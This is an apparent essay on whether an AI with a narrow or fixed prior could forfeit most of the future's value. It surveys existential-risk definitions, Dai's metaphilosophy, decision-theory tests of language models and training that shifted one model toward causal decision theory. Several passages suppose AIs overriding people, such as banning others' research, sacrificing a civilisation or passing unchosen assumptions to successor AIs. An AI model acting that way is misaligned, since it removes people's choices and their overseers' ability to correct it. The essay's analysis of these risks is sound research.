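Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. An existential catastrophe therefore need not kill anyone. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) distinguishes several kinds besides extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. This includes futures in which people have mature technology but use it so badly that they achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. (Bostrom's remaining kind is a mature civilisation that later ruins its good prospects.)

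A narrow prior could lead to either stagnation or flawed realisation. An AI that never trades acausally may have all the technology it needs but fail to use it well, which is flawed realisation. An AI that never investigates a real oracle causes stagnation, because technological maturity would include hypercomputation if physics allows it. The inhabitants would probably believe they had reached the limit. Both labels apply only if the failure is permanent, and the definition of flawed realisation includes the word "dismally", which is odd for a civilisation whose members are all happy.

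Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020) puts more weight on permanence. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he understands as the set of futures still open to us. A civilisation that ignores the box has not destroyed its potential as long as it could still change its mind. Ord also allows for catastrophes that people want. In one of his examples, as with the ignored box, value is missing but nobody suffers. People replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are.

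The label affects what people should do under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against the rule on the grounds that less drastic losses can also become permanent, for instance when a world government or an AI locks in a society's values and institutions. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, objects that most such events would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could otherwise have had, so they already count as existential catastrophes. The civilisation with 100 units out of 1,000 is exactly at that threshold.

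Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad. A forfeited opportunity can be very good compared with the present but very bad compared with the best attainable future.

### Good futures that miss most of the value

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that many apparently wonderful futures fall into this category. They measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A future has a value of 30 per cent, for example, if it is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. The "best feasible" future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go.

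Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. If this utopia is less than half as good as the best feasible future, a coin toss between that future and extinction would be better than a guarantee of the utopia. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious, but conclude that futures like it probably fall far short of the best one.

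One reason is that the utopia uses only one solar system out of all the reachable galaxies. Another is that a single flaw may spoil the rest. They model this by multiplying scores between 0 and 1 for separate features of a future. With scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average is 0.78 but the product is 0.02. Their list of possible flaws includes never trading acausally or doing it badly, failing to take seriously the idea that we live in a simulation, and mishandling infinite value. A one-universe prior could cause all of these.

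A civilisation's value can be modelled as a product of factors, so that one flaw can wipe out the rest, but this fits some flaws better than others. If a civilisation consists of machines that feel nothing, its peace and freedom may be worthless too. But a civilisation that misses a trade with another universe keeps everything it has at home. Its loss is large only if the other universe had a great deal to offer, which Treutlein's wager is meant to show.

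In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren. Even our own world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value possible.

### What people would notice

The victims of a missed opportunity, if there are any, are harder to identify than a plague's, because they are people who never came to exist or distant beings whom nobody helped. If the civilisation in Oesterheld's example refuses to create art for others, any beings who go on suffering are in places it will never see. But a lack of visible victims does not mean there are none. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many past societies practised slavery and subjugated women, and that the wrong was often not obvious even to the people who suffered it.

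Catastrophes often give some warning, such as a local outbreak before a pandemic. An AI with a narrow prior may give none, because its forecasts can still be excellent. Philosophical agreement doesn't reliably show that a question is settled, either. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) compares philosophy to Schmidhuber's self-correcting programs, which eventually settle on an answer but never indicate that they have finished. Even if a civilisation had agreed for a thousand years that other universes do not matter, a new argument could still change its mind.

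Extinction is bad on most moral views, but how bad a forfeited opportunity is depends much more on whose values are correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill list people with different moral outlooks who see different catastrophes in the present world. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, socialists to extreme inequality, and cosmopolitans to restrictive immigration policies and children dying of preventable diseases. Even if they are all right that most value is missing, they would disagree about how to get it. The size of a loss in other universes also depends on how much a larger universe should count, which is disputed. Someone who thinks a good civilisation already comes close to an upper limit on value would say that almost nothing was lost.

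People living through a catastrophe would object to it, but people in a good civilisation with a narrow prior would probably be content. Their contentment is some evidence that their lives are good, but little evidence about what else was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this situation to that of people who get what they wanted and soon see how much better things could still be. They add that the comparison may be too hopeful, because future people could engineer themselves to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

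Extinction is permanent, but many catastrophes are not. Europe's population, for example, eventually recovered from the Black Death. A forfeited opportunity can be easier to undo than even a recoverable catastrophe, because an AI that ignored the box yesterday can test it today. The loss becomes permanent when the aliens leave or the resources run out, and this may happen without anyone noticing.

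### Four mistakes an AI might make

The table applies the two definitions to four mistakes, using the same illustrative units.

| What the AI does | Before, or if the AI had not acted | Outcome | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never investigates a real oracle | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Spends all reachable resources before reconsidering its prior | 550 on average | 100 | 1,000 |
| Falls victim to agents it did not believe in | 100 | 20 | 1,000 |
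| Sacrifices a good civilisation for a multiverse that does not exist | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The AI that never investigates the oracle forfeits an opportunity but causes no catastrophe. If it also forbids everyone else to investigate, as in Dai's story, it harms the people who would have investigated. If the ban is permanent and the oracle would have transformed their lives, it is reasonable to call the ban a catastrophe.

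The AI that spends the resources is the hardest to classify. Suppose it uses them to build a civilisation worth 100. If it had waited, there would have been an even chance of someone correcting the prior and reaching 1,000, and otherwise the outcome would still have been 100. Waiting therefore had an expected value of 550. Spending the resources makes nobody's life worse, so it is not a catastrophe in the everyday sense, which concerns how people's lives go and not the chances they had. But it permanently closes off the better futures, which makes it an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

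Spending nearly all resources might be much less harmful than spending all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a civilisation trading across universes would approach its most valuable partners first, so additional resources would bring diminishing gains. An AI that had kept 1 per cent of its resources might therefore still get far more than 1 per cent of the benefit.

Exploitation by unexpected agents is an ordinary catastrophe, even though it comes from the same false assumption as ignoring the oracle. Suppose thieves own a halting box and want the AI's 256-bit encryption key. They take an encrypted message that they would recognise once decoded, and write a program that tries every key beginning with 0, stops if one decodes the message, and otherwise runs forever. They use the box to find out whether the program will stop, which gives them the first bit of the key. Similar questions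 give them the other bits one at a time, so at one question an hour they have the whole key in under eleven days. The AI believes the key is safe because an ordinary search of every key would take far longer than the age of the universe.

After the first theft, the AI would probably suspect a leak. After several, it could learn that its keys fail within eleven days, a simple computable pattern, and change them every week. The damage therefore depends on how much it loses before it learns this. Disbelief protects an AI from acausal threats, but these thieves can steal from it whether or not it believes in them.

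The AI that sacrifices its civilisation also causes a catastrophe, with victims who would certainly object. No opportunity was available, so nobody had forfeited anything before it acted. The decision might still have been correct by the AI's own standards. If its values are linear, the reasoning that favoured searching for a universe a trillion times richer, despite the long odds, would favour this sacrifice too. The AI might never discover its mistake.

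### Which loss matters more

MacAskill uses arithmetic to argue for giving priority to missed value. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, will achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising the future's value from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as making survival certain.

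Extinction is still worse than a forfeited opportunity, because an extinct civilisation forfeits the opportunity too. In the earlier units, extinction leaves 0 out of 1,000 and the forfeited opportunity leaves 100. The forfeited opportunity is the bigger problem only in terms of how much we could gain by fixing it. If the civilisation was never going to use the boxes, saving it from extinction preserves 100 units, while persuading it to use them adds 900.

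*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula for comparing the two kinds of improvement:

gain from an action = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript x means with the action, and b means without it. In one of the paper's examples, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but would make the future 5 per cent less valuable by limiting diversity and freedom. If K_b is 100, the first part of the formula is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The government does more harm than good, yet Maxipok implies that we should create it. By the same calculation, an AI that removed this risk but kept a narrow prior forever would do more harm than good if the prior reduced the average value of the future by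 more than 1 per cent.

MacAskill thinks the quality of the future is probably harder to influence than survival, and he claims only that the two are of similar priority. The doubt about influence is even greater for excluded worlds, because nobody knows whether we can affect anything in them.

On the opposing view, people have a stronger reason to prevent harm than to secure a gain that nobody would miss. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and the inhabitants of a happy civilisation lose nothing they ever had. But in MacAskill's calculation, most of the loss from extinction is also an unrealised gain, the value of future lives that never begin. If that value is excluded, extinction is still terrible, because billions of people would die, but it no longer outweighs every other disaster by an astronomical factor. Someone who dismisses forfeited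 opportunities for this reason therefore cannot use the lost future to explain why extinction matters so much more.

Common intuitions treat gains and harms differently. A common-sense utopia ten times as large does not seem ten times as good, but *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a hell ten times as large may well be ten times as bad. The paper also considers what follows if a utopia in one solar system is already close to the maximum possible value, but suffering has no such limit. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so if the chance that someone will fill them all with suffering is above roughly one in 10^22, humanity's survival is bad on average. Few people who start from the intuition would accept that conclusion.

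A milder version gives harms extra weight without limiting the value of gains. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. This gives a sense of how large the weight might be, although he is not comparing a fall with a missed gain. If falls counted ten times as much, the fall from 100 to 20 would count as 800, still less than the missed gain of 900. A missed gain a thousand times larger would easily outweigh any such adjustment, so the disagreement would again be about whether gains of that size are real.

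Both views often recommend preventing catastrophe first, because a civilisation that survives and keeps its resources can investigate oracles and other universes later. They conflict mainly when preventing a catastrophe requires a permanent commitment, as with the world government.

### How much philosophical error could cost

*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a rare attempt to put numbers on this kind of loss. Christiano's opponent, probably Dai, cited John von Neumann's advice that the United States attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had nuclear weapons. If the attack would have served Americans' real values, they lost a great deal by failing to understand those values; otherwise, following the advice would have been the serious mistake.

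Christiano guessed that gaps in the best available philosophical understanding destroy about 1 to 2 per cent of the future's value per doubling, apparently meaning each doubling of the economy. He expected AI to create new problems faster than philosophy could solve them, losing a further 1 to 2 per cent. He compared this with a loss of 10 to 20 per cent from AI risk itself, an estimate he repeated on AXRP in 2021. He called all these figures "very made up".

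Christiano's opponent replied that even a loss of 1 per cent per doubling adds up. Over thirty doublings it comes to about 26 per cent, and a loss of 2 per cent per doubling comes to about 45 per cent. He also objected that Christiano had left out the harm people do by acting on worse philosophy than the best available, which AI could either correct or make permanent.

They then discussed how to divide resources between saving, consumption and altruism. The opponent thought that he would very probably change his own division by at least 10 per cent if he learned his true values, and that an expected loss above 10 per cent was defensible. But a change in allocation can cause a much smaller loss of value. Suppose the ideal is to save half and spend half, and value is proportional to the square root of the product of saving and spending. Saving 60 per cent instead would then lose only about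 2 per cent of the value. The opponent's better argument was that people who save more may end up controlling more of the universe, so small mistakes in saving could greatly affect whose values shape it.

Christiano answered that the future depends on a very large number of such questions. If each one reduced the future's value by 10 per cent, almost all of it would be lost, since fifty independent losses of that size would leave about 0.5 per cent. He thought that someone unsure whether value is this fragile should plan mainly for the possibility that it is not. Moorhouse and MacAskill's multiplication model implies what Christiano found implausible, that most futures lose nearly all their value through the combined effect of separate flaws.

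Neither of them applied these figures to worlds that an AI's prior excludes. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* warns that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably cause "astronomical (or beyond astronomical) waste", but gives no percentage. If there were a 5 per cent chance that a fixed prior forfeits half of all attainable value, the expected loss would be 2.5 per cent, more than Christiano allowed for a doubling. With a chance of one in a thousand, it would be 0.05 per cent, far below his estimate for AI risk proper.

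## Whether an advanced AI would correct the assumption, and what designers could do

The AI in Dai's story keeps its mistaken prior however much evidence it sees. Dai generalised the point in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. People once had no concept of probability, but they developed one, went on to develop expected utility and the Solomonoff prior, and then began to suspect that this prior was wrong or incomplete. Dai argued that an agent built to maximise expected utility using that prior could never come to suspect this, however intelligent it was in other ways.

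He found it strange that people could take it, since evolution would not have selected foragers for their ability to handle such questions. Perhaps nearly all minds can do philosophy and utility maximisers are an exception. Perhaps the ability is a side effect of something else that evolution selected for, or perhaps humans were just lucky. If nearly all minds have the ability, an advanced AI would probably correct its own assumptions. If humans were lucky, designers would have to work out what the ability consists of and build it in.

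One commenter replied with a parody that treated human astronomy as a mystery, even though eyes that evolved to spot predators can also see stars and nobody thinks this needs a deep explanation. Another pointed out that people may have blind spots that keep them from noticing those same blind spots. Dai accepted this, but thought there was a reasonable chance that a single general ability to philosophise could overcome all of them.

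### Why the agent does not notice

A person whose theories all failed might decide that the truth was something she hadn't thought of, but Bayes' rule has no such step. To update the probability of "none of the above", an agent needs to know how likely the evidence would be if all its other hypotheses were false, and nothing determines that likelihood.

A poor fit doesn't alert the agent either, because updating depends only on how well the hypotheses predict the evidence compared with each other. A low probability for the evidence isn't a warning in itself, since any particular sequence of a hundred fair coin tosses has a probability of 2^(−100) even under the correct hypothesis.

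Designers could add an alarm that goes off when the agent's log loss is much higher than it expected. This would catch many bad models, but not the one in Dai's story. A reasoner who thinks the box tosses coins expects a log loss of exactly 1 bit per answer, which is what it gets. To catch that one, the alarm would have to check specifically whether the answers were correct. With the full Solomonoff prior, the agent learns to forecast the answers well, so its log loss is even less likely to set off an alarm.

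### Two replies to Dai

Commenters again raised Yudkowsky's 2009 reply that the prior already includes any computable person's reasoning. One concluded that if a person could become convinced that the box is an oracle, the agent could too. Another objected that the agent would only predict what the person would say, while believing the person was mistaken.

Each of them was partly right. The agent would eventually forecast nearly as well as the believer, but it would still have no hypothesis under which the box is an oracle, which can affect its choice between plans. Yudkowsky came close to accepting this when he wrote that in a world with hypercomputers, an AI that represented its beliefs in logic might sometimes make better decisions, although it would not predict its observations any better.

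The other reply is that nobody needs to build an agent with a permanently fixed prior. A commenter argued that people and animals do not have such priors, that an agent with one would adapt badly, and that it was hard to see why anyone would want such an agent. This is a good reply to the claim that advanced AI is bound to have the problem, but it does not guarantee that an AI able to rewrite itself would avoid it.

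In 2009 Dai discussed one such design, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change would be an improvement. Its proofs rely on its initial axioms about its environment. If those axioms imply that the world is computable, the machine will never find a proof that preparing for oracles would help. Dai suggested that a machine should also adopt changes that are only likely to be improvements, as people do, but added that nobody yet knew how to make a machine handle that kind of uncertainty.

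### Trained networks have no list of hypotheses

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, and further training rewards useful answers and successful actions. No one writes down a prior, although the network has biases that affect what it concludes from evidence. An engineer therefore has no list of hypotheses to check for whether oracles were left out.

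A language model gives every possible next word some probability, so it can always write "this box is a halting oracle". The probability of that sentence depends on what text is likely to come next, so it could be high in a science-fiction story and low in a physics exam. It does not measure how much the model would pay for the box.

These systems can reason about infinite objects. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space, must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. The model constructed an operator for which no such subspace exists.

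*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers, which all accepted it. The proof uses the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without giving a procedure for producing them. An AI that could consider only what programs can generate seems unlikely to make much progress in such mathematics.

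Yet the proof is a finite string of symbols that one program found and others checked, so it also supports Yudkowsky's point that computable reasoning can be about almost anything. Proving a theorem about an infinite space does not require an opinion on whether nature contains one, so an AI could be an expert on halting oracles and still refuse every sensible offer to buy one.

### What models say about Newcomb's problem

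There is more evidence about whether models accept the kind of reasoning behind acausal trade, much of it from Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. An opaque box holds a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. Under evidential decision theory, your choice is evidence about the prediction, so if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only the opaque box is worth 990,000 dollars on average and taking both is worth 11,000.

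*every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* put the problem to seven leading models in early 2026, and all of them chose one box. The test then reduced the prize from a million dollars to 1,001. With a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate, taking one box is then worth about 991 dollars and taking both is worth about 1,010, so both theories recommend taking both. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. Grok did the calculation and got the same result as DeepSeek, but still chose one box. Staying with one box makes sense only if the predictor is right more than 99.95 per cent of the time, so some of the models may have been repeating a familiar answer.

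The same models also answered the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which resembles the question of whether one is in a simulation. Beauty is put to sleep and a fair coin is tossed. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember any earlier waking. All seven models answered that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one third. A natural extension of this reasoning, which Azhar and colleagues reject in cosmology, favours theories that contain more observers like oneself. It would make an AI more willing to believe that it is one of many simulated copies. The test used only a few prompts per model, so it shows what these models tend to answer but not how stable those answers are.

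Models may also act differently from how they say they would. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an earlier test, warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Its pilot results suggested that models were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves than to take one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have much the same structure.

Epoch AI describes a larger test, DTBench, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It has 407 questions with correct answers, which measure how well a model understands such problems. Another 130 questions, about the model's attitudes, have no agreed answers. A model could therefore answer all 407 correctly and still take either side on the other 130.

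*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies how models treat partners that resemble them, and reports that information about similarity can lead them to cooperate. One of its measures is how often two models give the same answers to decision-theory questions. Two models answering at random would agree about 34 per cent of the time. Deciding whether to cooperate with a similar partner is closer to the judgement an AI would have to make in acausal trade, though the models in this study are told how similar they are.

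Designers could also test the halting box more directly by giving an AI agent a budget and offering it a fake oracle that answers questions about programs whose behaviour they have already worked out. They could see whether the agent asks for a trial and how many correct answers it needs before it pays. The result would be hard to interpret if the agent suspected a test, which would be reasonable because a real oracle is so unlikely.

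### Training that changes a model's decision theory

Ordinary training might change these attitudes without anyone intending it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played games against copies of itself. If both cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got nothing. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

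For each game, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each one by its average result against the other 15. Training then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose 8 answers cooperate and 8 defect. A cooperating answer meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so it scores

(7 × 1 − 8 × 1) ÷ 15 = −0.07.

A defecting answer is paired with 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and scores (8 × 2) ÷ 15, or 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though all 16 answers would score 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected.

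After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. The model never agreed before training that cooperating with a copy is irrational, but it agreed in 18 of 20 samples afterwards. This new view was evidently not very stable, because when asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this game, the model never answered yes, before or after training.

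The researchers designed the games to produce the effect with few resources, and they think companies are very unlikely to train on anything so direct. More realistic training might have a weaker effect, and other training might easily override it. They also report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 samples. This theory treats a choice as the output of a procedure that copies and predictors may also be running, so it recommends cooperating with a copy.

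Causal decision theory gives no reason to trade acausally, so this kind of training could make an AI give up such trade even if it were convinced that other universes exist.

### Beliefs about mathematics that nobody has settled

Logical induction, the algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues mentioned earlier, supplies part of what Dai was missing in 2009. It works like a market. Each statement in a formal language has a share that pays 1 if the statement is provable, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Simple programs trade these shares, and the algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If there is a pattern to which programs stop, some trader would profit from any prices that ignored it, so the prices come to reflect the pattern long before anyone proves it.

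In the limit, every statement that the axioms do not refute gets a probability above zero. "The box answers every halting question correctly" can be such a statement, so this reasoner would not rule it out as Dai's AI does. But the algorithm is far too slow to use and does not choose actions. Its guarantees also cover only the long run, so its beliefs could still be poor on the day the aliens visit.

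### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is for agents whose hypotheses are each too simple to describe the world fully. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian one can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent evaluates each plan by the worst result the hypothesis allows.

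For the twin devices discussed earlier, such a hypothesis could be "B repeats A", without specifying A's digits. For the halting box, it could be "at least 90 per cent of the answers are right", without specifying which ones or how the box works. The box in the earlier example cost 2,000 units and answered 10,000 questions. In the worst case the hypothesis allows, the agent gains 9,000 units from right answers and loses 1,000 from wrong ones, which leaves a profit of 6,000 after paying for the box. The agent can therefore buy the box without deciding whether it is computable.

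If the hypothesis guaranteed only 55 per cent, the worst case would be a gain of 1,000, and the agent would refuse. It would also refuse if the hypothesis did not rule out the box exploding. This caution protects the agent from bad purchases but makes it miss good ones. Designers also still have to decide which partial hypotheses the agent starts with. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage in the worst case, which is different from an advantage in finding rare opportunities.

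### Agents that include themselves in the world

AIXI treats its own choices as coming from outside the world it is predicting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that consider whole universes that include them, and so predict their own actions as well as their observations.

A prior that favours short programs affects how an agent thinks about other agents. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify one agent. Specifying two unrelated agents takes about 2,000 bits, but specifying two identical ones takes only 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to copy, say 20 bits. The prior therefore gives a universe with two identical agents 2^980 times as much weight as one with two unrelated agents, other things being equal. An agent with this prior expects similar agents to behave similarly, so it treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that they will cooperate too.

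The paper uses reflective oracles to avoid an endless loop when two such agents predict each other. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how programs behave, including programs that can consult the oracle. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails, and one wants the choices to match while the other wants them to differ. No definite prediction can be right, because one of the agents would change its choice. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability of heads is exactly one half, so both agents can toss a coin and correctly predict each other's odds.

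These agents come much closer than AIXI to reasoning about acausal trade. Their hypothesis class covers all computable universes and is extended to some that contain agents like themselves, but it is still fixed. Covering universes with halting boxes would require a separate extension.

### Room for new ideas

An AI could also reserve some probability for hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet. This reserve has to stay outside ordinary updating, or it could nearly disappear before anyone thinks of a new hypothesis. Suppose designers give 1 per cent to "something else" and treat it as predicting every yes-or-no observation with even odds. After twenty observations that some known hypothesis predicted with certainty, the reserve would have fallen to about one in a hundred million.

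If the designers instead refill the reserve to 1 per cent every day, the AI needs a rule for how much of the reserve a new hypothesis gets. Anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits all past data perfectly by writing the data into it. The Solomonoff prior keeps such hypotheses from getting much probability by giving less to longer ones. But a hypothesis's length depends on the language used to describe it, and an oracle may have a short description only in a language the AI does not yet use.

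The problem is worse for an AI that follows plans it made before seeing the evidence. There is a good reason to build one, though, illustrated by a thought experiment called "counterfactual mugging" that commenters on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* discussed. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for 100 dollars. On heads, it gives you 10,000 dollars, but only if it expects that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 4,950 dollars on average. An agent that updates after seeing tails refuses to pay, because paying would then only lose it 100 dollars. The predictor expects this refusal, so the agent doesn't get the 10,000 dollars on heads either.

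An "updateless" agent pays, because it follows whichever policy looked best from its original point of view. If that point of view left out halting boxes or other universes, the agent will keep judging its policies as if those things were impossible. An open-minded version would revise its policy whenever it thought of a new hypothesis, but it is hard to define beforehand how this should work. If an AI commits itself to whatever a wiser version of its original self would have chosen, and defines "wiser" as having more time to think with the same list of hypotheses, it makes the omission permanent. If the definition is looser, someone who wanted to exploit the AI could present a threat as a new idea.

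### Waiting, and what waiting cannot settle

Many of these problems would matter less if the AI put off irreversible choices. It could leave most of its resources unused, avoid permanent commitments and keep its prior open to revision. Based on the earlier figures for cosmic expansion, even a long delay may lose very little.

But an AI with competitors may not be able to wait, and some apparently harmless steps are irreversible. For example, learning too much about a distant agent can undermine evidential cooperation, and an AI cannot unlearn what it knows. The AI must also decide when it has thought for long enough, which is itself a philosophical judgement.

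For many of these questions, it is sensible to build an AI that shares our goals and let it find the answers. An aligned AI with more time and ability than any human would probably be much better at determining whether physics allows oracles, because experiments and proofs would correct its mistakes.

Other questions have no such check. In the trading example, with q at 0.8 and g at 3, helping is worthwhile if r, the increase in the partner's chance of helping, is above about 0.42. Suppose two copies of an aligned AI estimate r at 0.6, and one justifies the estimate to the other by pointing out that the same methods have produced excellent forecasts for years. None of those forecasts was about agents that nobody can observe, and no future result will show whether 0.6 was too high. The copies could ask what their designers would have concluded after ideal reflection, but they would then need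 a view about which kinds of reflection are ideal.

Such questions have been called "wisdom concepts". They include how to choose a prior, how to count copies of oneself and what to do about hypotheses one has not thought of. The answers help determine what would count as a catastrophic mistake, and no objective test shows which answers are right. An AI can be excellent at mathematics and have no wish to harm anyone, yet start from attitudes to these questions that people would reject if they understood them. Alignment could be defined to include having the right attitudes, but then an AI's good behaviour would not show that it was aligned.

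This is a reason to be careful about what the first trusted AIs take for granted. It is a weaker reason for people to settle the questions first, since people can't test the answers either. Improving AI's philosophical reasoning would help with both problems, but a skill is hard to train when nobody can grade the results, and a system that only sounded wise might be more dangerous than one that was plainly unwise. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai discussed whether AIs' philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

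### How urgent the problem is

There is a strong case for leaving this problem until later. One commenter on Dai's 2010 essay compared the subject to counting angels on pinheads. Preferring simple explanations has worked for hundreds of years, and if it ever stops working, people can adopt whatever works instead. No one has found a halting box, or given a convincing account of how a well-behaved AI under human control could soon cause a disaster because its prior was too narrow. The longer people search for such an account without success, the less likely it is that one exists. Working on the problem also takes up time that researchers could spend on more immediate dangers.

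The case for starting now is that early attitudes may last. Companies are already training models to deal with other agents, and the Kimi experiment shows that such training can change a model's view of decision theory as a side effect. If AIs help design their successors, they may pass on assumptions that nobody chose. Competition could also force decisions about commitments or threats before anyone has thought them through.

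These arguments mostly address different parts of the problem. Designers can probably wait to deal with the exclusion of uncomputable physics, because today's systems have no fixed prior that rules it out and a useful oracle would produce evidence. Attitudes to copies, predictors and distant agents are harder to leave for later, since training is already shaping them and observation may never correct them. Developers can track these attitudes with little effort by asking a model the 130 attitude questions before and after each stage of training and investigating any large change. Training changed Kimi's views in only 70 steps, and while people control the training, a similar effort could probably change them back. That would become much harder once AIs with those views were deciding how to train the next ones.
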